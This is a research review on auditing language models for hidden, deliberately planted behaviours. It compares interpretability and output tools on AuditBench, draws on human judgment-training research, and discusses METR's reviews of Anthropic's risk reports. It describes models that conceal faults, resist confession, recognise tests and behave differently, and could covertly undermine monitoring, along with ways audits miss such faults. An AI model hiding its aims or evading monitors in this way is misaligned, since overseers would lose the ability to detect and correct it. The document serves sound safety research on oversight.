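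Much of the output tools' success also depended on how researchers had planted the behaviours. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits of the two types of document-trained model, which implies about 31% for the other types. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault will readily generate more of them. On the hardest type, trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

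The models had learned to resist questioning but had not been trained to resist interpretability tools, so these tools should have had an advantage. In comments on a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, one reader said the result meaningfully lowered their confidence in this kind of interpretability for auditing. Another replied that it counts mostly against the current tools, since researchers have explored little of what is possible. The second view fits the evidence better because the benchmark tested five tools on variants of one model, but that view gives overseers no reason to rely on current tools.

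### Why correct readings did not produce correct verdicts

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence without improving the auditor's success, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. To detect it, they tested each tool's output without an auditor. In one test, Haiku 4.5 made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour from the output alone. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model that knew the hidden behaviour, judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it.

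The test with Sonnet comes close to measuring cue validity but probably overestimates it, because a label may look revealing only to someone who already knows the answer. The researchers told Sonnet to reject vague or generic evidence, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

They offer three explanations for the gap.

#### The auditor uses the tool too little or badly

The auditor did not use text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available, and it often wasted prefilling by starting the target's replies with words the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposed some of the behaviours planted with documents, but the auditor found these behaviours in only about 15% of runs when given text completion without the scaffold.

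Haiku 4.5 also wrote the prompts for the scaffolded tools, so the improvement from about 35% to between 52% and 58% came from a better routine rather than a more capable model. Human auditors might gain as much from a good checklist, but nobody has tested this on AuditBench.

In the lens model, a cue the auditor never collects has zero utilization. A study that gives the judge every cue would miss failures to collect them.

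However, underuse is a poor explanation for the internal tools' disappointing results. The sparse autoencoder, activation oracle and logit lens each returned readings from the same 50 prompts and required no input from the auditor, so the auditor couldn't have made the readings worse by asking for them badly, though it could fail to request them. The steering tools replaced the normal chat function, so the auditor could not question the target without using them.

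#### Misleading evidence displaces useful questions

Auditors that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as auditors with chat alone. In half of these runs, they used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which auditors without Petri almost never raised. Most of Petri's standard scenarios concern sabotage, which has little to do with the planted behaviours. Honesty steering caused similar trouble by making models report faults they did not have.

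The lens model describes part of this well. The auditor gave too much weight to weak cues, so its matching was poor. In the lens model, a weak cue does no harm if the judge weights it correctly. But in an audit, reading and checking a weak cue takes time the auditor could have spent on better questions.

The same tool can help with one behaviour and hurt with another. With Petri, the auditor recognized models that defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but recognized models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 of 64, down from 60. A regression on the cues the auditor saw would not fully explain that drop, because part of it came from the auditor not asking certain questions.

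These auditors also let Petri's report direct the investigation rather than falling back on what they had observed themselves. The report consists of model outputs, so this doesn't show whether they prefer evidence from model internals.

#### The auditor has the right clue but not the right hypothesis

One example of this problem is the auditors that saw sparse autoencoder labels about competitive programming formats but did not discover that the model cheats on programming tests. The same problem occurs with evidence from model outputs. One planted behaviour makes a model steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described exactly this, but the auditors mistook it for sycophancy.

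The lens model fits this problem worst because its judges rate something the researcher has already named, such as a patient's IQ. The AuditBench auditor has to think of a possible fault before it can weigh the evidence, and coming up with a hypothesis is much harder than checking one.

Researchers could separate the two steps by showing some auditors the list of 14 behaviours and asking them for the probability of each. If internal readings improved these probabilities but not the guesses auditors made without the list, the difficulty would be in forming hypotheses. Researchers could also use the probabilities to calculate matching and consistency.

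### A case where internal readings helped

One AuditBench model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. In the version trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the auditor found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with sparse autoencoder labels.

The labels mentioned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, so the auditor asked the model about AI policy until it noticed that the model objected to regulation of AI in particular. The auditor therefore used the internal evidence to choose a topic and based its conclusion on the model's answers.

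The auditor did even better on the same model with other tools, succeeding in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion. Internal access helped, but an auditor without it could have learned the same thing by collecting more varied outputs.

A rise from one to eight would be unlikely to happen by chance in a single comparison planned in advance, but Sheshadri and colleagues chose this example from 672 combinations of model and tool. The model was also one of 12 they had set aside for developing the tools. It alone adds almost six points to the activation oracle's average improvement on models of its type.

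### Do stronger auditors close the gap?

Haiku 4.5 was much less capable than the best models available in 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. No one appears to have published a rerun of AuditBench with a stronger auditor, so the best evidence comes from other tools and other tasks.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, kept the standard AuditBench auditor and gave it a better tool. They trained a small set of extra weights on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours. A new model with these weights added tends to describe what it has learned to do. The auditor succeeded in 59% of audits with this tool, versus 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best of the earlier internal tools.

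The advantage over output tools may be smaller than this suggests. Sheshadri and colleagues found that faulty data had taught many of their KTO-trained models to add imaginary user messages to their replies. After they retrained the models and repeated their experiments, scaffolded text completion reached 58.0%. Shenoy and colleagues' comparison seems to predate this correction.

The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models (89%), but the auditor succeeded much less often. A single correct description among many wrong ones doesn't help an auditor much if it can't tell which one is correct.

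Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a stronger auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in their tests on the chocolate model. Natural-language autoencoders helped it even when it could search all the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected those habits.

Part of this advantage may come from the scoring. The researchers had changed an earlier grading rule to give credit for evidence from internals, so a report could win by citing a reading in which the model labelled its own behaviour as a reward-model bias. Giving credit for the reading was reasonable here because it was true. But an auditor could win by trusting the reading without checking it against other evidence, and the test included no harmless model on which such trust would be a mistake.

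The same experiment shows that a stronger auditor can still search in the wrong place. Auditors who had all the training data assumed that the fault came from later training and looked mostly there. They did better with only the early training data, which included the invented Oxford study. In this case a simple search usually found the study at once, and the researchers called the autoencoder "almost a distraction".

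In an earlier attempt at this auditing game, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, reported that a single AI auditor succeeded in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Success rose to 42% when they ran many auditors in parallel and pooled the findings, which gives an auditor more chances to abandon a bad first idea.

More capable auditors can't benefit from readings that contain nothing new. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, internal readings changed the answers of much stronger models without making those answers more accurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, cites this result and describes making such tools clearly useful to AI agents as an open challenge.

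#### An independent test on medical biases

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted one of three biases in copies of a smaller Llama model that answers medical questions. Each model tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, or choose low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor, Gemma 4 31B, investigated 163 of these models with and without internal tools.

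At the start of each audit with a tool, the auditor saw ten of the model's answers with the internal readings beside them, which made the tool hard to overlook. Honesty steering, a sparse autoencoder, and a method that shows which words an activation points towards all helped the auditor find the racial bias. But steering made it worse at finding the age bias, so showing an auditor the evidence doesn't guarantee an improvement.

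With outputs alone, the auditor did best on models whose reasoning traces openly mentioned the bias. The auditor's success correlated at 0.79 with how often a model mentioned it. The models were not trained in what to write in their traces, so the traces were more candid than those of a model trained to conceal something.

It is also easy to give an AI auditor sham readings. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) describes 600 audit reports that a small language model wrote under ten evidence conditions. In one condition, the internal evidence came from the wrong case but kept the same format. The researchers do not claim that internal access generally improves audits.

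### What carries over to people

There is little evidence comparing people with AI auditors. Three of four human teams found the planted aim in the chocolate model's original auditing game, while Bricken and colleagues' single auditor succeeded in 13% of runs. Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and each team had several people working together, while the auditor was one agent. AI models have also improved much since 2025. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a person would fail wherever an AI auditor has failed.

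Findings about the evidence itself carry over best from AI auditors to human overseers. A false confession from a steered model is false whether an AI or a person reads it, and both have to work out what a vague label means. People have also struggled with some of these tools directly. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes researchers' attempts to use the oracles on a range of safety tasks.

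How often an AI auditor calls a tool is much weaker evidence of how often a person would use it, because the agent's choices depend on its training, instructions and token budget. A person may open an unfamiliar tool out of curiosity, or avoid it because it looks difficult. People also read far more slowly. An agent can take in 100 replies or the readings from 50 prompts in one step, whereas a person would skim them or ask for a summary, so the scaffolded tools that worked best for Haiku 4.5 could overwhelm a human auditor.

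Human auditors have the advantage of remembering earlier audits. An AuditBench auditor starts each audit without that memory, so it can't distinguish labels that appear for nearly every model from unusual ones. A person who had audited 20 models would start to learn the difference. Researchers could give an AI auditor similar information by showing it readings from an unaltered model for comparison.

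The way researchers plant a behaviour affects both human and AI auditors, because it changes how informative the tools' readings are. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) trained 61 small models with seven methods and found that the choice of method strongly affected how easily interpretability tools exposed the planted behaviour. More realistic training often made it harder to find. In Pando's car-buying models, training had damaged the ability to hold an ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues found that when retraining did less damage, the logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had recovered the most ability. Artificial training can therefore make internal tools look either better or worse than they would on a fault that arose naturally.

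AI auditors are good for testing whether a tool's output contains usable evidence and for discarding displays that mislead any reader. They can't show how much weight a person would give that evidence. To measure that, researchers would have to give people and AI auditors the same dossiers and compare how much weight each gives the evidence, as Bisantz and Pritchett did with people and alerting algorithms.

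People will often work with an AI auditor and read its report. The practitioners in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) worried that an auditing model may reproduce its own blind spots, and they wanted to evaluate the auditing agent as well as the target. Even if the agent had studied the target's internals, its report would be another model's output, and readers would need the original readings to check the agent's interpretation.

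## Can training change which evidence overseers use?

Unlike the agents in AuditBench, human auditors remember earlier audits and can learn from them. Whether they learn to weight internal readings better probably depends on the feedback they get. In lens-model experiments, people have improved most reliably when they were told how informative each cue was. Telling them only whether their judgments were right has often helped little, and has sometimes made their judgments worse.

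### Three kinds of feedback

Suppose an auditor has rated 80 models for signs of a hidden aim, and a trainer knows which of them have one. The trainer could give three kinds of feedback:

- Outcome feedback is the right answer to each case: "You rated model 12 harmless, but it had a hidden aim."
- Cognitive feedback describes the auditor's own policy. For the auditor in the earlier worked example, it would be "You gave the transcripts a weight of 0.7 and the internal readings a weight of 0.1."
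- Task information describes how the cues relate to the truth: "On these models, the best weights are 0.3 for the transcripts and 0.6 for the readings."

The auditor can learn directly what to change only from task information. Cognitive feedback shows the auditor's current weights but not the right ones. With outcome feedback, the auditor has to work out the right weights from many separate results, and good judgment doesn't guarantee a right answer. In the worked example, even the best weights leave 55% of the variance in the truth unexplained. An auditor who already used them would still make many mistakes, and might abandon them because of a single mistake.

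### What the learning studies found

Karelaia and Hogarth compared people's first and last blocks of cases in tasks that gave them a chance to learn. Over about 100 cases, the product of matching and consistency (G × R_s) rose by 0.20 on average. Matching is how well people weight the cues, and consistency is how steadily they apply those weights.

| Feedback | Number of tasks | G × R_s at the start | Average gain |
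|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Outcome feedback | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Cognitive feedback | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Task information | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Some tasks combined several kinds of feedback and count in more than one row. The gain was largest with task information, but people in those tasks also started lowest. Adding the gains to the starting levels puts all four groups between about 0.70 and 0.77. Karelaia and Hogarth warn against reading much into the raw gains because the groups started at different levels.

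They also ran regressions that adjusted for the starting level and features of the task, in which task information added between 0.08 and 0.12 to the gain in G × R_s, while outcome and cognitive feedback had no reliable benefit. In the worked example, an extra 0.10 would raise the auditor's achievement from 0.27 to about 0.34. But they found no significant effect of task information on achievement itself, so this analysis alone is only modest evidence that task information makes people more accurate.

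The benefit of learning also seemed to depend on how strongly the cues correlated. With highly correlated cues, G × R_s averaged 0.83 in tasks that allowed learning and 0.46 in tasks that did not. With uncorrelated cues, the averages were 0.73 and 0.72. This is discouraging for auditors, because how they weight transcripts and readings matters most when the two do not duplicate each other. However, some of these averages come from only a dozen tasks, and the tasks differed in other ways.

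### Experiments that compared kinds of feedback

Experiments that assign people to different kinds of feedback avoid the problem of unequal tasks. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) summarizes several. In 1973, Hammond, Summers and Deane gave 30 students the right answer after every case, information about the task, or both. The right answers were unnecessary for improvement and impeded it. In 1965, Todd and Hammond asked 72 students to estimate a number from the size of a circle and the positions of two marks on it. Students who could compare the weight they gave each cue with how well it predicted the number did better than those who saw only the right answers, and seeing the answers as well did not help further.

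Cognitive feedback seems to contribute little to such results. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor concluded in a 1989 review that task information was probably the part that improved performance. *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, 1992) tested this with 133 students who predicted how many games baseball teams would win. A week later, the students made the predictions again, some after receiving feedback. Those who received task information did better than those who received no feedback. Information about their own weights did not help, either alone or in addition to task information.

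The students reacted similarly to every kind of feedback, although only one kind worked. A course for auditors could therefore get good reviews without improving anyone's judgment.

Feedback in real audits would also contain errors. If a model causes no trouble for a year after an auditor clears it, the developer may record the verdict as correct even if the model has a hidden aim. In a 1973 experiment that Holzworth describes, Connolly and Miklausich added errors to outcome feedback. As the errors increased, participants made worse judgments, mainly because they applied what they had learned less consistently.

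Task information does not always help either. *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* reports an experiment in which 972 people each made 300 predictions from cues with only two values. No type of feedback improved their performance, and most types made it worse. Weston, Newell and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, explained this result with three later experiments, which found that feedback on such cues can help if it lets people work out which answer a cue points to.

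That condition matters for internal readings because it is often unclear which conclusion they support. If a reading suggests that a model suspects it is being tested, an auditor might take it as a sign of a hidden aim or as an ordinary reaction to an artificial scenario. Telling the auditor that the reading is "highly informative" would be useless without also saying which of these interpretations it supports.

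### Telling operators how good their aid is

An interpretability tool can be good or bad, so overseers need information about the tool as well as the model. Seong and Bisantz (2008), in *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust*, studied this kind of information with a simulated aircraft identification task. Participants received estimates from automated aids of varying quality. Some also received a description of the aid in lens-model terms, which the researchers call meta-information. The title uses the term cognitive feedback, which many researchers apply to all lens-model information. But for the person using the aid, meta-information works more like task information, because it helps show how good the aid's estimates are.

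Participants who had the meta-information made significantly better judgments and could compensate for a poor aid. Their trust also matched the aid's quality more closely. This is some of the most relevant evidence for overseers because the information improved people's judgments as well as changing their trust.

The experimenters could measure how good each aid was because they knew what each aircraft was. Developers of interpretability tools can do the same only on models whose hidden aims they know. Sheshadri and colleagues' results varied greatly with the model and its training, so an auditor who relies on a tool's average quality could misjudge how well it works on the model being audited.

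Here is an invented example of what an auditor would need to know. A developer tests a tool on 40 practice models from each of two model families, half with a hidden aim and half without:

| | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on models with a hidden aim | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Alarms on harmless models | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Chance of a hidden aim after an alarm, if half the models have one | 75% | 57% |
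| Chance of a hidden aim after no alarm, if half the models have one | 13% | 46% |
| Chance of a hidden aim after an alarm, if one model in 20 has one | 14% | 7% |

An auditor should give the tool considerable weight in the first family and very little in the second. The last row matters because auditors trained on sets where half the models are guilty may take an alarm far too seriously in ordinary work. With only 20 models, the true alarm rate behind "8 of 20" could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

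### Training when the cues are weak

Teaching overseers to weigh cues better is of limited use if no cue is very informative. Hartwig and Bond found that this is the main problem in lie detection, where training helps only a little.

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with untrained control groups. Training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, detection of lies by 0.42, and recognition of truths by only 0.06. When the training directed people to signs of honesty, only their recognition of truths improved.

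Levine puts such gains at four or five percentage points, or roughly the difference between 11 and 12 right answers out of 20. In a 2012 meta-analysis that Levine discusses, training raised accuracy on lies from 49% to 55%, while accuracy on truths fell from 58% to 56%. Part of the effect may be suspicion, since someone who judges more statements to be lies will catch more liars without getting better at telling them from honest people.

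Levine and colleagues tested this in 2005 by including groups that learned useless cues. In one experiment, people who learned cues that distinguished the lies in the test material were right 58% of the time, compared with 56% for people who learned useless cues and 50% for people with no training. Both sorts of training made people judge more statements to be lies. In another experiment, the group that did worst had learned the cues mentioned earlier, which mostly turned out to be signs of honesty in the test material.

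The content of the training matters. Hauch and colleagues found larger effects from teaching people to examine what speakers said than from teaching them to watch behaviour. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to a course on recognizing fleeting facial expressions, a bogus course or no training. Those who took the real course were no better at detecting lies in five videos.

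#### Knowing the right cues

Training could also fail because people may know which cues are valid but be unable to use them. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people how 17 features of a statement, such as contradictions or the amount of detail, relate to lying. Each person then judged eight statements, half of them lies, from a recording or a transcript.

People held 5.5 correct beliefs on average. Those with more correct beliefs rated true statements as slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14) but did not rate lies as less credible (0.01). When people had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", the correlation between the number of correct beliefs and accuracy was 0.12 for truths and −0.03 for lies. Neither of these two correlations was statistically significant, although the paper's abstract reports a small association for truths.

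This is weaker evidence against teaching than it seems. With only four truths and four lies per person, luck strongly affects each person's score, which would hide a moderate relationship. Few people knew many of the right cues, and the researchers did not teach them any. Still, recognizing from a list that liars contradict themselves is much easier than noticing a contradiction in a story. Similarly, an auditor could know that readings about graders are informative in a certain model but fail to recognize one that is worded differently.

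### Practising with an aid that fails

Trainers can let people experience an aid's weaknesses instead of describing them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) asked engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could also check the tank and valve readings themselves.

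The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. During training, it missed two of the ten faults for about half the students and worked perfectly for the rest. In the test, it missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and gave a false diagnosis of the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned and experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute when nothing seemed wrong | 14.4 | 19.1 |
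| Did not notice the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The students who had received only a warning noticed the second missed fault almost as often as the others. A single experience in the test was apparently enough for most of them, while the warning by itself had much less effect.

But experience with missed faults did not make the students more careful about false diagnoses. Both groups checked about 60% of the information they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of all students carried out the wrong repair. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, by contrast, students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful when the aid reported no fault.

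So an auditor who has seen a tool miss hidden aims may learn not to rely on the absence of a warning, but still believe false alarms as readily as before. Training would need to include both kinds of failure. The comparison is not exact, because the students could look up the true state of the system with a few clicks, while auditors usually have nothing as reliable to check a reading against.

About a fifth of the students who carried out the wrong repair followed the aid even though they had checked everything they needed to discover the error. The analysis included only 23 students, so this is just a few people, but auditors who did the same would look careful in a log of which readings they opened.

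The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid too readily. Bahner and colleagues' results on the false diagnosis fit that conclusion. Their results on missed faults suggest that training can at least reduce one form of the problem, although nearly a fifth of the students with experience still overlooked each fault.

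Too many failures in training could cause the opposite error. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that bad experiences with an aid affect people's later behaviour more strongly than good ones. If a course consists mainly of cases where internal readings mislead, auditors may reasonably stop using the readings. Auditors also need cases where the readings are right and the transcripts are wrong.

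### Teaching people where a model errs

Onboarding introduces people to an AI system's strengths and weaknesses before they work with it. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) tested an early version in which people practised on selected examples. About half worked out where the AI tended to make mistakes, and their performance improved. They may also have been more attentive or skilled to begin with.

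Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had software write the rules for when to rely on the AI, so that people did not have to discover them. The researchers first recorded how people decided alone and when they relied on the AI. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar cases in which people would do better by relying on the AI more or less than they had. A language model described each group in a sentence, and the software improved the description by finding cases that fit it but were outside the group, or were in the group but did not fit it. The researchers then taught people the rules.

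These onboarding lessons made people working with an AI system 5.2% more accurate at spotting traffic lights in noisy images. But the lessons had no effect when people used GPT-3.5 to help answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge. Showing people recommendations about when to use the AI, without the lessons, made their answers worse.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons failed on MMLU. They measured whether a pattern of errors is worth teaching in two ways:

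coverage = the model's errors that fit the pattern / all the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern / right answers that fit the pattern

A rule such as "don't trust the model with hard problems" has high coverage but a low error ratio, because the model also gets many hard problems right. The researchers looked for patterns with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had such patterns on MMLU, so there were failure patterns to teach people. But the method Mozannar and colleagues had used did not recover the known patterns accurately, so people may have learned poor rules.

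More capable models may have fewer error patterns that overseers can be taught to recognize. On a set of school mathematics problems, excluding one skill that the researchers set aside as an outlier, GPT-3.5 had five teachable patterns that covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%, so an overseer who learned it perfectly would still have no warning of the rest. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and an overseer would learn little about their successors from a list of either one's weaknesses.

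Stringham and colleagues also measured how well people predicted whether the model would succeed or fail. Team accuracy can miss this skill, because a person may correctly suspect that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Teaching had a positive effect on these predictions that team accuracy had not shown.

An auditor can likewise learn when a tool's readings are unreliable and still have no better way to discover a hidden aim. A study of auditor training should therefore measure both whether auditors can predict when a reading will be wrong and whether their verdicts improve. The onboarding experiments taught people about errors in a model's answers, not in reports about its internals, but the same method would work on a tool with enough known successes and failures.

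### Learning to read explanations

A short lesson in reading explanations could correct simple misreadings. In the CoAX experiments, for example, a few people ignored the features' values when they read importance scores. Practice with explanations helped people in those experiments predict the AI's answers, but noticing when an explanation exposes a fault is a different skill.

Telling people what to look for can help only if the display shows it. In Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiment, a warning led people to reject the flawed model when they had scores for named concepts, but not when they had SmoothGrad maps. Those maps looked almost the same whether or not the model used the irrelevant signal, so training people to read them could not have revealed the flaw.

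The most useful lesson for auditors who use activation readers may be that a model can represent an idea without using it. If a reading mentions a reward, the auditor should ask whether the idea affected what the model did. Nobody has shown that this lesson would help people, but trainers could test it by comparing auditors' predictions before and after the lesson. The auditors would predict the effects of edits to a prompt, as Karvonen and colleagues' AI predictors did.

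### What a course for auditors could teach

The validity of internal readings varies between models, so no single weight for them is correct. A course could teach auditors to look up or measure a tool's validity on models similar to the target, and to adjust how much they rely on it. The lens-model experiments suggest telling auditors the tool's validity directly, along with the rates of missed aims and false alarms, instead of waiting for them to infer it from their own results.

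People can unlearn the weights they give to cues, but this takes time even in simple tasks. In a 1965 experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers (also summarized by Holzworth), 29 nurses made 200 predictions from three cues and saw the right answer after each one. For the first 100 cases, the best weights were 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the nurses ranked the cues correctly within 20 cases. The researchers then changed the weights to 0, 1/3 and 2/3 but kept the same cues, and the nurses did not rank the cues correctly until the third block of 20 cases. An auditor who moves to a new family of models could not expect 60 audits with immediate answers, so a warning that the cues' validities have changed would be especially valuable.

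Practice models should come from several families and have behaviours planted in several ways. Otherwise auditors may learn to recognise only the traces of one training method, as Levine's participants learned cues that worked only for particular speakers. Many of the models should be harmless, and trainers should tell auditors how common hidden aims are in the practice set and why that rate may not apply elsewhere.

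Auditors could also learn to test a tool on the target itself. For example, a developer could train a copy of the target to have a known, harmless quirk and see whether the tool reveals it. If the tool misses the quirk, auditors would have a strong reason to give little weight to cases where it finds nothing. Detecting the quirk would provide only limited reassurance, since planted quirks may be unusually easy to detect.

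To find out whether such a course works, researchers would have to test auditors on model families that the course did not cover. They should compare the course with no course and with a sham course of the same length that teaches plausible but useless signs. If both courses make auditors flag more models, but only the real one helps them distinguish hidden aims from harmless behaviour, the auditors who took the real course have learned to use the evidence. Recording auditors' verdicts before and after they see the internal readings would show whether the improvement came from the readings or from reading the transcripts more carefully.

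## What do reviews of frontier models rest on, and how should procedures handle internal evidence?

Even well-trained auditors work within a procedure that determines which evidence they receive, in what order, and what happens after a worrying reading. In late 2026, the procedures with the most at stake are reviews of frontier models, the most capable models that AI companies have built. METR, a non-profit that evaluates such models, has published several of these reviews and has based its verdicts mainly on what the models can do.

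### The grounds for recent verdicts

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally. The argument starts from the claim that these models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine people's methods for evaluating and monitoring them. Several later claims take roughly this form: if a model had a dangerous aim, signs of it would probably have appeared, and none did.

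How reassuring a clean result is depends on how likely the assessment was to catch a dangerous hidden aim. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has such an aim, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. If the assessment would catch 90% of such aims, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would catch only 30%, the chance is still about 7%. Transcripts alone can't show which catch rate is closer to the truth, because a model that could hide its aim would also produce clean transcripts. Internal evidence could contribute most by helping to settle this.

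In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

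An overseer who reaches a verdict on these grounds could sensibly give internal readings very little weight. Researchers find out what a model can't do by setting it hard tasks and looking at the results, which are output evidence. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, its hidden aims matter less to the verdict, and so does any tool that might reveal them.

The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they saw the developer's written account of any interpretability results but not the readings themselves. Even so, examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

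METR's earlier reviews had a similar basis. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk, relying on experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's limited capabilities, even though misaligned reasoning could have gone unnoticed. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used Anthropic's report and system card, outside research, its own capability measurements and some confidential material. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was over the sensitivity of the alignment assessment (the quantity that varied from 90% to 30% in the example above), which the model's awareness of being tested might have lowered.

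As models become more capable, reviewers can rely less on limited capability as a reason to consider them safe. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from them. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, and added only a few tests of its own. By November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers still agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. These three assessments concern research ability, not hidden aims, so there is no reason to expect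 them to depend on interpretability. But if reviewers can no longer argue that a model is too weak to do great harm, they will need better evidence about its aims.

### Internal evidence in system cards and monitors

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. The 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes a use of interpretability that Neel Nanda cites as an influential case study in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The model often seemed to recognize Anthropic's misalignment tests as tests, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Researchers found internal representations related to this recognition and suppressed them while the model responded, and misaligned behaviour increased in some cases.

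Researchers in that experiment used the model's internals mainly to obtain better outputs. They altered its activations and then judged its behaviour in the ordinary way. Readers of the system card have to trust that the intervention removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested without otherwise changing the model, though they don't have to trust an activation reader's description. Suppressing a representation could also disrupt the model's reasoning, in which case the extra misbehaviour would be weak evidence of what an unaltered model would do outside a test.

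Anthropic's interpretability team, whose long-term aim had been to explain a model's mechanisms completely, now puts more emphasis on this kind of practical work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives several reasons for the change, including that a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

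According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The people making this judgment build the tools, so they have more reason to overstate their value than to understate it. An overseer could reasonably conclude that a reading from such a tool deserves investigation but should rarely decide a case alone.

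An overseer who correctly learned to rely on reasoning traces from older models would give newer models' traces too much weight if those traces reveal less. This could happen even if the traces look the same.

### Why written reasons do not give the weights

A review lists the reasons for its verdict, but readers can't tell from the list how much each reason influenced the reviewers. People generally describe imperfectly how they weighed evidence, and an organization's report can differ further from what persuaded the reviewers because several people agree on the wording, the developer may comment on a draft, and some of the most persuasive evidence may be confidential. A long passage on interpretability could support a conclusion that the reviewers had already reached from capability tests, while a short passage could describe the finding that ended a disagreement.

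A reviewer may also agree with a developer's conclusion on the basis of different evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of model use, which METR criticized for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It agreed that the risk was very low based on its own evaluations since the model's release and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key domain.

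In the same review, METR wrote that it would probably disagree with the conclusion if it had to rely only on the evidence in the report. Readers can therefore compare its verdicts with and without the outside evidence, which comes close to measuring that evidence's effect. Reviewers could do the same for interpretability by stating what they would have concluded without the internal findings. This would be only a self-report unless they recorded that verdict before seeing the findings.

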